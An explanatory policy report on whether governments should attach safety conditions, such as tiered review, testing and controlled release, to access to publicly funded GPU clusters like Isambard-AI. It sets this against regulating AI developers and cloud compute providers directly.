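# Safety conditions on the users of publicly supported GPU clusters

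## Public GPU clusters and the conditions a government could set

Public compute is computing capacity that a government wholly or partly pays for and gives to chosen users. The newest public compute is in GPU clusters, where a fast network connects hundreds or thousands of AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) so that they can work on a single job. Governments buy these clusters mainly so that universities, small firms and public bodies can do AI research that would otherwise require a large technology company's budget. Some of that research could do harm. Because a government already chooses the users, it could also set safety conditions, which are duties meant to reduce harm from the AI systems that users build or run. Specialists disagree about whether it should. Some want duties that increase with the amount of compute; others would rather regulate AI developers and all compute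 providers, both public and commercial; and others want access to stay open and more public compute to go to safety research.

### A request for a million GPU-hours

In the summer of 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's public research funder, took applications for time on Isambard-AI, a national cluster in Bristol. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) allowed a project to request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, to use over six or twelve months. A GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. A team that requested a million GPU-hours, the maximum UKRI set in an earlier round, would be asking for an eighth of the 8 million on offer. That would keep about 230 chips running day and night for six months, or the whole machine for nearly eight days, and the team would pay nothing.

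Suppose the team wants to train a model on genetic and protein data and use it to design medicines. The proposal fits the list of priorities, which includes both medical research and engineering biology. But a model that can propose better antivirals may also help someone make a virus more harmful, so whoever grants the GPU hours has to decide what to require in return. UKRI's reviewers score proposals on four criteria: fit with the priorities, ambition, experience with GPUs together with a real need for more of them, and the applicants' handling of "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations". Only the last criterion gives reviewers an obvious place to ask about the risk from viruses.

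### The machine, its queue and the people around it

*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes a cluster of 5,448 Nvidia chips in a modular data centre on a car park at the edge of Bristol, with liquid cooling, two fast storage systems and a power draw of under 5 megawatts. It puts the cost at over £200 million for the hardware, or over £300 million including five to six years of power and staff. The network matters as much as the chips, because training a large model spreads the work over many GPUs that exchange results at every step, and a slow connection leaves most of them idle.

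Users share the machine through a job scheduler, the software that manages the queue. A user submits a short script that specifies the program to run, the number of chips and a time limit. The scheduler waits until enough chips are free, starts the job, ends it when the time runs out and deducts the GPU-hours from the project's allocation, the fixed number of hours the funder has granted. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected many users to come from commercial cloud services, so Isambard-AI also offers interactive access through a web browser. In both cases, the usage accounts record who ran a job, on how many chips and for how long, but not whether it trained a weather model or a chatbot.

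A funder pays for the cluster, an operator runs it, and users compute on it. For Isambard-AI, the funders are the government and UKRI, and the operator is the University of Bristol. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page lists five hardware companies, including Nvidia, as partners in the wider programme. The funder picks the projects. Under UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* (2026), each applicant reviews up to five other applicants' proposals, a partly random draw decides some awards, and a joint team from UKRI and the science ministry makes the final choice. Users accept UKRI's terms by logging in.

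A safety condition on Isambard-AI would come from the funder, but engineers in Bristol would have to carry out much of it. The funder could require job monitoring in a single paragraph, while the operator would need staff to do it. The hosting agreement seems the natural place to settle who pays for them, and Britain may soon write another such agreement. In July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has since changed its name, was seeking a site for a further national machine through its *Expression of Interest*.

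### Four families of public compute

Not every government owns a machine in this way. Davies and Vipra conducted more than twenty interviews with policymakers and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) then sorted public compute into four types. The types differ in who holds the machine, which determines who could enforce a condition.

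| Family | Examples | Who controls the machine |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose facilities | US Department of Energy supercomputers; the EU's EuroHPC programme | A national laboratory or research institution |
| AI-focused facilities | The UK's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI; the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | In Britain a university; in the US pilot a mix of public bodies and companies |
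| Decentralised networks | China's city-owned data centres; India's Open Cloud Compute | Many local owners: largely public in the Chinese example, private in the Indian one |
| Vouchers and subsidies for commercial cloud | The IndiaAI Mission | The cloud company |

The arrangements lower in the table give the government less control. At a national laboratory, the body that grants users access can also cut it off. With vouchers, the government controls only the subsidy, which it can refuse or withdraw. The cloud company runs the jobs and keeps the logs, so the government has to impose safety conditions by contract, through a flow-down clause that obliges the recipient of public support to pass a duty on to its own users. Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers leave public institutions with less control over the infrastructure and over what people build with it.

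Real programmes mix the families. The NAIRR pilot combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions. Such contributions often arrive as cloud credits or donated hardware, so a researcher with a public award may well be using a company's chips. Private clusters that rely on public land, power connections or licences fall outside the scheme, because the government helps to build them but doesn't help anyone get access to them.

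### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) made the first full argument for attaching duties to chips rather than to data, software or people, an approach it called compute governance. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes, credit T. Hwang with raising the subject in less detail in 2018. The argument starts from the observation that more training compute has reliably produced more capable general-purpose models. The compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Compute also has four properties that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack.

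Compute is detectable because a cluster fit for training the most capable models holds tens of thousands of chips, draws dozens of megawatts and needs building permits and a large power connection. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and two users cannot have the same chip at the same moment. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free once they are published. Compute is also quantifiable because chips can be counted and have known speeds. Its supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs at the time of the paper.

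Sastry and colleagues were thinking mostly of regulators who face a whole industry. On a public cluster, the first three properties are almost automatic. The government knows where the machine is because it paid for it, and the operator already meters the hours and can close an account. The concentrated supply chain helps much less. It gives leverage to a state that controls the sale of chips, but a team that fails to get hours in Bristol can rent similar chips from a commercial cloud if it has the money. The reach of conditions on public compute therefore depends a good deal on how many users have no alternative.

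The paper uses the four properties to identify three things that governments could do better. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how; reports of large training runs would improve it. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems people build by changing who gets compute, and publicly owned supercomputers are one of the paper's central examples. Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. These capacities overlap. In the paper's example, a government that withholds compute from a rule-breaker is using allocation to enforce its rules. A safety condition on access works the same way.

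The authors disagree about which of their mechanisms, if any, are desirable, but the paper concludes that subsidised compute must come with oversight. Although it predicts that the overwhelming majority of academic and non-profit users will do socially useful work, it notes that poorly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields.

It also lists reasons to be careful. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability over time, and a narrow model may be dangerous at small scale. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, reflected this last concern. Developers had to report a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The medicine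 team would have fallen under the lower threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute alone and reserving compute-based controls for risks that justify acting in advance.

### How to turn GPU-hours into training compute

Allocations come in GPU-hours, while laws and policies that use a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which duties begin) count in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A single multiplication links them:

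training compute in FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak FLOP per second is one chip's theoretical maximum, and it depends heavily on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Isambard-AI can reach 21 × 10^18 operations per second with 8-bit numbers but only about 0.25 × 10^18 with 64-bit numbers, a more than eightyfold difference, so an operator has to know which format a job uses. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the job achieves, which is below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

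The operator can get the GPU-hours from its own accounts and the peak speed from the manufacturer's specification, but it must ask the user for the utilisation or measure it. Regulators already accept calculations of this kind. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models set out a hardware-based approach alongside one based on the model's design. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), gives tracking GPUs as the example of the hardware-based approach. Under the same EU rules, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and its provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that amount.

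An operator who applies the formula to a whole allocation gets the most compute those hours can add to any one model. The actual amount is usually lower, because teams spend many of their hours on trial runs, failures and other experiments. The result can also understate a model's total compute. If the medicine team starts from a model that someone else trained, Bristol's accounts don't include the earlier compute.

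Even so, GPU-hours are a convenient way to sort applicants, and Britain already uses them for this. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists one route for up to 10,000 GPU-hours, another for small and medium-sized firms for up to 20,000, and an open call for 50,000 to 1.4 million. Staff assess requests on the two smaller routes promptly as they arrive, while the open call has fixed deadlines and peer review. Larger requests thus already get more scrutiny for scientific merit, and the proposal for tiered access would also give them more scrutiny for safety.

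### What a government could ask for, and when

A government can impose duties at four stages of a project, and its hold on the user weakens as the project goes on.

When a team applies, the government can ask for an identity check, a statement of purpose and a risk assessment. The identity check covers the team and whoever is behind it. The statement of purpose covers the model, the data and the intended users. The risk assessment describes the harm that the finished system might do and what the team will do about it. The government has full control at this point because it can refuse the application, but it knows little about what the system will be able to do. The medicine team can state whether its data will include viruses that infect humans, but nobody can predict with much confidence what a model will be good at before it is trained.

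Once a run has started, a government could require logging, containment and incident reporting. Logging means keeping records of jobs that someone can examine later. Containment means preventing the AI system from reaching computers outside its permitted space, which matters most for agents, programs that take many steps on their own. Incident reporting means that the team must quickly tell the operator about events such as theft of the model or the discovery of an unexpected dangerous ability. The operator can also stop the job. The British funders already reserve the right to pause access, though only to make way for high-priority projects and urgent national needs. In an earlier call, UKRI treated the first month as a trial for teams without a previous small award, and withheld their full hours until they had shown that their plan was feasible. A funder could similarly withhold hours until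 after a safety check.

The natural conditions to set before a model's release are testing and an outside audit. Testers check whether the model gives real help with tasks such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and an auditor from outside the team reviews their work. The main reason to act this early, according to Sastry and colleagues, is that a finished model runs on little compute, its copies are easy to share, and regulators can't find every computer that runs one. But by this stage the team has used most of its computing time and may have copied the model elsewhere, so the funder has little left to withhold. Testing also takes money and skills that a small laboratory may not have, and a condition that ignored this would in practice exclude the users for whom governments build public clusters.

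After training, a government can require reports on how people use the model and on problems that come to light. It can also limit the sharing of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run it. For example, a team might let others query the model through a website but not download it. At this stage the government can enforce its conditions only through the contract, by claiming money back or refusing future GPU hours. Nobody can recall weights that strangers have downloaded, so a limit on sharing is useful only if the user agreed to it at the start.

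### Conditions with other purposes

Public clusters already have many conditions on their use, most of them unrelated to this kind of harm. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) compares access conditions in six jurisdictions. The EU requires users to belong to an organisation in a participating state and to publish their research. India forbids the resale of subsidised compute. The comparison lists no requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities; the closest condition is China's registration requirement for large language models.

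British users must also follow subsidy rules. In the 2026 call, the value of the compute could make up at most 70% of the eligible costs of a small firm's feasibility study and 35% of those of a medium-sized firm's experimental development. Data-protection law governs how users handle personal information. UKRI also expects projects to check their partners under its research-security programme, Trusted Research and Innovation. These rules protect competition, privacy and national interests, but a project could follow all of them and still produce a dangerous model.

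Safety conditions sometimes overlap with conditions set for other reasons. A check on a foreign partner serves research security, but it may also keep out someone who wants to misuse a model, and the identity check in a safety scheme could probably reuse most of the same paperwork. Publication requirements, however, can conflict directly with safety. Davies and Vipra found that open publication and particular licences were the most common requirements, and they suggest that clusters might ask users both to share their trained models and to carry out safety testing. Most projects could do both without much difficulty. But if the medicine team's model failed its safety tests, the team would be obliged to share a model that it ought not to release, so its contract would need to state which duty takes priority.

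## The case for safety conditions that rise with the amount of compute

Few projects on a public cluster will produce a model that anyone needs to hold back. If every user had to arrange the tests that the medicine team's model needs, a lecturer who wanted GPU time for a class would first have to find a specialist in biological weapons. Tiered access avoids this by placing few requirements on users with small compute allocations and more on those with large ones.

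### From tiers for data to tiers for compute

In May 2022 the NAIRR Task Force, a panel Congress had created to plan a national AI research resource, published an interim report and asked for comments. The panel proposed an ethics review of all research done on the resource and yearly training for users. It also proposed tiered access to sensitive data, with an open zone for everyone and secure enclaves for people who work with confidential records, but it did not propose similar tiers for computing time.

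In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) supported the Task Force's plans for protecting data but argued that it had done too little about the AI systems that people would build. The two researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, proposed extending the tiers to compute. Because compute is scarce, the operator already has to choose between projects. They wanted that choice to depend partly on how responsibly the applicants work, alongside scientific merit and practicability. They also wanted everyone involved to take more care as the allocation grew.

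Small users would face minimal requirements or none. They might have to describe their planned use and sign a code of conduct, and staff would spot-check whether they used the compute for that purpose.

Large users would have to do much more, starting with following the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing harm from AI systems that the US standards agency NIST was then drafting. They would also go through an extended review and agree policies on how they would publish the model and how others could use it. To find risks the review had missed, the operator could require an outside audit or a red-team exercise, in which testers try to make the system fail or do harm. Another option was to open the model to a few dozen researchers at first and pay a bounty to anyone who found a flaw.

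The final measure was controlled release. Heim and Anderljung wanted the resource to host models and let researchers use them through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers. Filters and monitoring would catch misuse. A team could then share its model with other scientists without handing out the weights, which would ease the conflict between publication and safety. Heim and Anderljung also wanted the platform to support fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and research into a model's inner workings, so that outsiders could do more than query the models.

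### Why use compute to set the tier

Heim and Anderljung start from the link between training compute and performance, which Sastry and colleagues later relied on too. Their examples are the language models GPT-3 and PaLM and the protein-structure system AlphaFold, all of which used a great deal of compute. Google trained PaLM for more than 64 days on thousands of chips, at an estimated cloud price of $9 million to $23 million. Data also affects performance, but there is no agreed measure of its quality, whereas anyone with the records can count compute.

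They then treat performance as a rough guide to impact, good or bad. A more capable system has more uses, so it matters more that its developers take care. People dispute how closely danger is related to capability, but this step requires only that very capable systems deserve more scrutiny than weak ones.

Safety conditions could instead depend on a project's intended use. Heim and Anderljung suggest that the operator could be stricter in high-risk fields such as health care and biometric identification, but they don't think this is enough, because people can use a system built for one purpose for another. They cite research showing that an AI tool for drug discovery could be repurposed to design toxic substances. The medicine team's project raises much the same problem, because a reviewer who looked only at its good stated purpose would approve it. General models are even harder to judge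 by intended use, because nobody can list their uses in advance.

Another advantage of compute, which Heim and Anderljung don't mention, is that the funder knows the number of GPU-hours before the work starts, when it has the most influence over the team.

### What taxpayers can ask for

A separate argument for conditions is that taxpayers fund public compute. Davies and Vipra describe it as a significant investment that should produce clear public benefits. They worry mainly about "value capture", where private interests take most of the gain, either by using the machines or by commercialising the results. They recommend that governments explore conditions on access to prevent this. Regulators and standards bodies could help write requirements for responsible AI practices and safety testing, but Davies and Vipra warn that overly restrictive terms could deter valuable research.

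Davies and Vipra's interviews covered Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the US, and they also held two roundtables with academics and people from civil society. They found that most jurisdictions were exploring conditions on use, but few programmes went beyond publication and licensing terms to ask for a share of profits or equity. The interviews are good evidence of what officials were considering, but they can't show whether any condition has reduced harm. Davies and Vipra call the specific mechanisms underdeveloped, and note that research funders, universities and regulators hold many of the powers needed to make them work.

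Their recommendation doesn't tie conditions to the size of an allocation, but the argument easily extends to doing so. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the medicine team's million hours would be a public grant worth $2 million. A funder can reasonably ask for more in return for that than for the roughly $1,000 of computing time a class might use.

But the taxpayer argument justifies setting conditions without settling which ones. It supports open publication at least as well as safety testing, and the two can conflict, as they might for the medicine team. The case for asking for safety tests still depends on Heim and Anderljung's argument about risk.

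### What the Task Force adopted and what it left out

The NAIRR Task Force's final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, appeared in January 2023, seven months after Heim and Anderljung's comment. It adopted the principle that review should become stricter as requests grow. For a small "startup" request, worth about $1,000 of computing time or storage, the applicant would fill in a simple form and staff would answer within two weeks. Larger research requests would go to quarterly peer-review panels, which would see a description of the work, its other funding and an estimate of the compute it needed. But the extra questions for large projects were mostly about merit and need.

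Ethics review would cover research proposals as well as data and other resources. The body running the resource would write the criteria with an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people, and would judge proposals on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. A proposal for a model that helps someone alter a virus could pass this review, since the model need not violate anyone's privacy or rights. Heim and Anderljung wanted large users to follow the NIST framework, but the NAIRR Task Force asked only that the operating body "consider" it when writing its own policies.

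The plan also provided for vetting users. It relied on the Five Safes, a British framework for protecting research data. Under this framework, the operator approves projects and people, users sign security agreements and complete training, and staff monitor access and control what leaves the system. These checks would help keep patients' records from leaking. They could also screen out some people with bad intentions, but they don't test what a trained model can do.

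The access, ethics and security provisions in the NAIRR Task Force's plan include no compute threshold, red-teaming of models or controlled release. Research products would be freely available once they were reasonably mature and documented. The plan made exceptions to open source for small businesses with federal research grants and for protected data, but not for dangerous models. Yet the task force expected large projects. It wanted at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters, and it estimated that the initial capacity could serve 25,000 ordinary researchers and up to 40 teams a year working at the scale of GPT-3.

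A draft bill in an appendix came closer to the tiered proposal. It directed officials to set requirements and create processes for reviewing applications and auditing research, all covering the safety of AI systems developed with the resource. Another clause called for more scrutiny depending on the value or type of resources requested. Officials could have built most of Heim and Anderljung's scheme on those two clauses, but they could also have satisfied both clauses with a questionnaire.

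Some of the 24 responses to the interim report addressed who should have access at all. *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommended admitting only researchers at US higher-education institutions for the first three years of a pilot. Stanford HAI argued that basic research was badly short of resources and that commercial firms weren't. The Task Force still kept a place for startups and small businesses with federal grants. Limiting eligibility is simple to administer, but university teams can also train hazardous models.

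California has since begun to plan its own public cluster, called CalCompute. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, creates a consortium to design the cluster and recommend how to choose its users and projects. The consortium's report is due by January 2027. The cluster's stated aim is to advance AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable, which would allow tiered conditions but does not require them. The law's safety duties apply to large AI developers, wherever they get their compute.

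### Three projects in a tiered scheme

Heim and Anderljung gave no numbers for their tiers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the leading model used 10^26 FLOP in its final training run, which was also the general reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. The middle tier could start at 0.01% of that, or 10^22 FLOP, and the top tier at 1%, or 10^24 FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 40% of a recent chip's peak with 16-bit numbers, the middle tier would start at about 7,000 GPU-hours and the top tier at about 700,000.

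| Project | GPU-hours | Most training compute it could supply | Share of leading model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university class trains small image classifiers | 500 | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.0007% | Bottom |
| A small firm adapts a language model to summarise patients' notes | 20,000 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.03% | Middle |
| The medicine team trains a model on genetic and protein data | 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4% | Top |

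The class has about $1,000 of computing time at $2 per hour. Its lecturer writes a paragraph about the course, signs the code of conduct and gets the hours within two weeks. During the term, staff might glance at the job records. If one job had used most of the allocation over a weekend, even though the students were supposed to run short exercises, staff would ask why.

The firm has the most compute that Isambard's route for small and medium-sized firms allows. Heim and Anderljung describe only the two ends of the scale, so a funder would have to decide what to ask in the middle. It could reasonably ask for everything it asks of the class, plus a written risk assessment that follows the NIST framework and a release plan. Staff would want to know how often the system leaves an allergy out of a summary, and whether a doctor will check the result. Because the system is for health care, they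 might also add a requirement from the top tier, such as outside testing, although the amount of compute alone wouldn't justify it.

Before the medicine team gets any hours, reviewers who understand virology read its plans for the training data, and the contract states what will happen if the model is too dangerous to publish. The funder might hand over a fifth of the hours and keep the rest until the team has passed an early check. After training, an outside red team tries to get the model to suggest changes that would make a virus more harmful. If the red team succeeds, the medicine team has to retrain the model on different data or restrict access to it. Otherwise, a few dozen outside researchers try the model and collect bounties for any flaws they find, and then other scientists can use it through an API that the cluster hosts. These steps could easily add months to the project. Heim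 and Anderljung don't settle who would pay for the audit, and a university laboratory may well not have the money.

The 8 million GPU-hours on offer in Bristol are enough for at most eleven top-tier projects in one round, so a small expert staff could review each one properly.

### Where to draw the lines

The scheme's weakest point is its choice of thresholds, which Heim and Anderljung admit will be challenging. They suggest a fraction of the compute used to train leading systems as a starting reference, because developers commonly report the compute of their final training runs and researchers have tracked these figures over time. Thresholds are also hard to set in laws that regulate developers directly.

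A threshold set as a fraction of the leading model's compute rises as that compute grows. Heim and Anderljung cite a doubling time of roughly six months, and at that rate the compute behind the leading model grows tenfold in about 20 months. In the example, the top tier would then start at 7 million GPU-hours and the middle tier at 70,000. The small firm would drop to the bottom tier and the medicine team to the middle, although the team's model would be just as dangerous as before. The top tier would be empty, because UKRI allows at most 1.4 million GPU-hours per project.

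One defence of the moving threshold is that most of the danger comes from new abilities, so another model from Bristol adds little danger if companies already sell better ones. This argument is fairly convincing for a chatbot but much less so for a specialised biological model, because the companies with the largest language models may not offer anything like it, or may let only a few customers use it.

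Heim and Anderljung's answer is to set different thresholds for different fields. They point out that the best protein-folding systems need much less compute than the best language models. President Biden's order similarly set a lower threshold for biological models. The medicine team could exceed that threshold fourteen times over, and it would stay in the top tier however large chatbots became. But someone then has to decide which field a project belongs to. A model trained on both protein sequences and scientific papers could count as biology or as language, so the operator would again have to judge purposes and data, which a compute threshold was meant to avoid.

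A project can also easily end up in the wrong tier. The NAIRR Task Force found AI workloads "extremely difficult to estimate in advance" and proposed letting users obtain supplements, advances and transfers from other accounts, or buy extra time if there was enough to spare. A project could therefore start in the middle tier and grow into the top one without another review. A team could also divide its work among several applications. To prevent this, the operator would have to add up the hours of related projects and reconsider the tier whenever a project received more time. Comparing a project's whole allocation, including failed runs, with someone else's final training run makes the project look larger than it is, but overestimating its size is probably better than underestimating it.

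Projects that start from an existing model are the hardest cases for tiers based on compute. In the same comment, Heim and Anderljung predicted that researchers would increasingly work with large pre-trained models, which they observed takes little compute. They estimated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably needed less than $100 of compute. If they were right about the trend, more and more work on very capable systems will fall into the bottom tier, including any attempt to adapt one for a harmful purpose.

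Their partial answer is to put access to the models in tiers as well. Researchers could use most hosted models freely but would have to apply for those with high potential for misuse, and the operator could restrict what they ask of such a model or how they modify it. This works for models that the resource hosts or reaches through an API, but not for a model that a user downloads elsewhere and brings to the cluster. A funder could make applicants name the model they start from, and could count its training compute as part of the project. But if the language model that the small firm starts from had taken 10^25 FLOP to train, the firm would be in the top tier with the medicine team, for a tool that summarises patients' notes.

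So no single number sorts projects well, but Heim and Anderljung don't propose relying on one. They want the operator to use compute, along with other measures, to decide what level of care to demand. A project in too high a tier loses time and money to reviews. If the tier is too low, the team has still described its plans and signed the code, and staff can move the project up if the description worries them. In the medicine team's case, the worrying part would be the sentence about viral data. A reviewer could spot it as easily in an application for 5,000 GPU-hours as in one for a million, provided that somebody with the right knowledge reads the small applications.

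## The case for regulating developers and all compute providers instead

The medicine team could avoid a virology review in Bristol by buying its GPU-hours from a commercial cloud provider instead. A million GPU-hours would cost about $2 million at the price assumed earlier, and the provider might ask for very little information. When the US Department of Commerce consulted on identity checks in 2021, commenters said that cloud companies had no standard set of questions for new customers. The companies normally asked for an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposal that followed.

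The companies that train the most capable models have even less reason to apply for time on public clusters. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observes that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with "hyperscalers", the few companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run the largest data centres. A condition on public clusters wouldn't cover that work. People who stress these two gaps want duties to apply to developers whatever machines they use, or to every compute provider, meaning any public or commercial body that lets others use its AI chips.

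### Renting around a rule

When a rule covers only one way of getting compute, companies can turn to another, as they did under American export controls. After the US tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon rose up the list of importers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an October 2023 rule also barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether that included renting. So Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips rented time on them in neighbouring countries, apparently within the law.

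A funder that set conditions only on its own cluster would leave a similar gap. The gap would matter less for academic groups, many of which apply for public hours because they can't afford commercial ones. Chinese technology companies had money and a stronger motive to look elsewhere, since the US had refused them the chips outright. A team in Bristol would have to pass a safety review to get $2 million of free computing, and many teams would accept that. The users most likely to leave are well-funded companies and anyone who expects to fail the review, including the people it is supposed to catch.

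### Duties that follow the developer

The EU and several American states have placed duties on developers, who must comply whether they train on their own chips, a rented cluster or a public one.

| Law | Which developers | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with a presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
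| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As amended in 2026, much the same group as in California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

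Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

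SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A large developer's framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, and how it protects unreleased weights. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also places its duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

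Developer laws handle borrowed models better than the tiered scheme, which could put the small firm with the patients' notes in the top tier. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes a model provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The small firm's 3 × 10^22 FLOP would be 0.3% of the compute used to train a 10^25 FLOP model. The duties therefore stay with the company that trained the model, which is far more likely to have the money and staff to test it.

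But these laws rely heavily on self-reporting by developers. A company adds up its own training compute, decides whether it has crossed the threshold and tells the regulator. Heim and colleagues doubt that such reports will always be reliable, because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. When they wrote, neither the EU's proposed act nor President Biden's executive order had robust spot checks or other practical ways to detect a violation. They proposed involving the companies that supply the chips.

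### Four roles for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* likens compute providers to airlines and banks. Governments require airlines to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people, and banks have similar duties towards their customers. Cloud companies already have a few such duties, such as reporting images of child sexual abuse. Few companies can supply enough chips to train the most capable models, and each typically serves several developers, so a regulator would deal with far fewer firms than a banking regulator does. Heim and colleagues give these providers four roles.

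A provider acts as a securer when it protects its customers' models. For example, it can make a model's weights harder to steal by guarding the data centre, keeping the chips' firmware up to date and running firewalls. The paper rates the usual measures as probably good enough against opportunistic attackers, if customers also take their own precautions, but not against persistent experts with ample resources.

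As a record keeper, the provider stores basic information about who used its chips and how heavily, much of which it already collects for billing. If an AI system malfunctioned and caused injuries or large financial losses, investigators could use these records to trace who built and ran it.

As a verifier, a compute provider checks what its customers claim. Suppose a developer has used enough compute to pass a reporting threshold but says it trained several small models, each below the threshold. The provider could compare this account with its own data on the jobs and refer any mismatch to the regulator. Heim and colleagues judged such checks feasible for very large jobs, although a provider could not verify the training data without access to the customer's files.

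Finally, a provider could act as an enforcer by refusing to start a training run above the threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government. It could also take milder steps, such as slowing a suspicious job or giving it fewer chips while someone investigates.

Much of the largest-scale training happens inside companies that own their chips. The proposal covers these companies too, since a developer could otherwise avoid the rules by calling its computing "internal". But a company that both trains a model and checks the training has an obvious reason to be lenient. The provider's roles are therefore most useful when developers rent their computing. For developers that own their chips, regulators still need to impose duties on the developer and have someone outside the company check compliance.

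Developers could also split their training among several providers or move it to a country with looser rules. To deal with splitting, Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form so that checks can work across companies. Their only remedy for moving training abroad is for many countries to adopt the scheme, and they admit they haven't worked out the legal details. They offer the scheme to complement rules on developers and to start a debate about which roles are practical.

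### Know-your-customer rules in the United States

The identity check has come closest to becoming law. Banks call it "know your customer" and must verify who a client is before opening an account. In January 2021 an executive order required the Commerce Department to propose a similar duty for cloud companies with foreign customers, mainly because of hackers who rented American servers, attacked someone and quickly moved to new ones. President Biden's order of October 2023 then added reports on AI training.

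Under the January 2024 proposal, American companies that rent out servers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report to the government any transaction they knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Neither duty covered American customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommended also recording and validating domestic customers who used compute at the scale of the leading models.

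Many people objected to the proposed identity checks. In the 2021 consultation, some commenters predicted that malicious users would know how to evade them, and most worried about the cost. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal lacked a coherent scope and didn't explain well enough what an adequate check would involve. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in its summary, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, that the definition of a large model could capture every sufficiently large one, with the Commerce Secretary setting the technical limits later.

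In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order, which had provided the basis for the reports on AI training. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security instead used export controls to address remote use of AI chips. In January 2026 it published terms in the Federal Register under which some chips could go to China, provided that the buyer ran "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep banned parties from using them remotely.

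A much broader rule followed on 19 November 2026, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. It took effect at once, although the public has 60 days to comment. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power, and it applies to data centres anywhere in the world, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that already supplies such companies has 90 days to get a licence.

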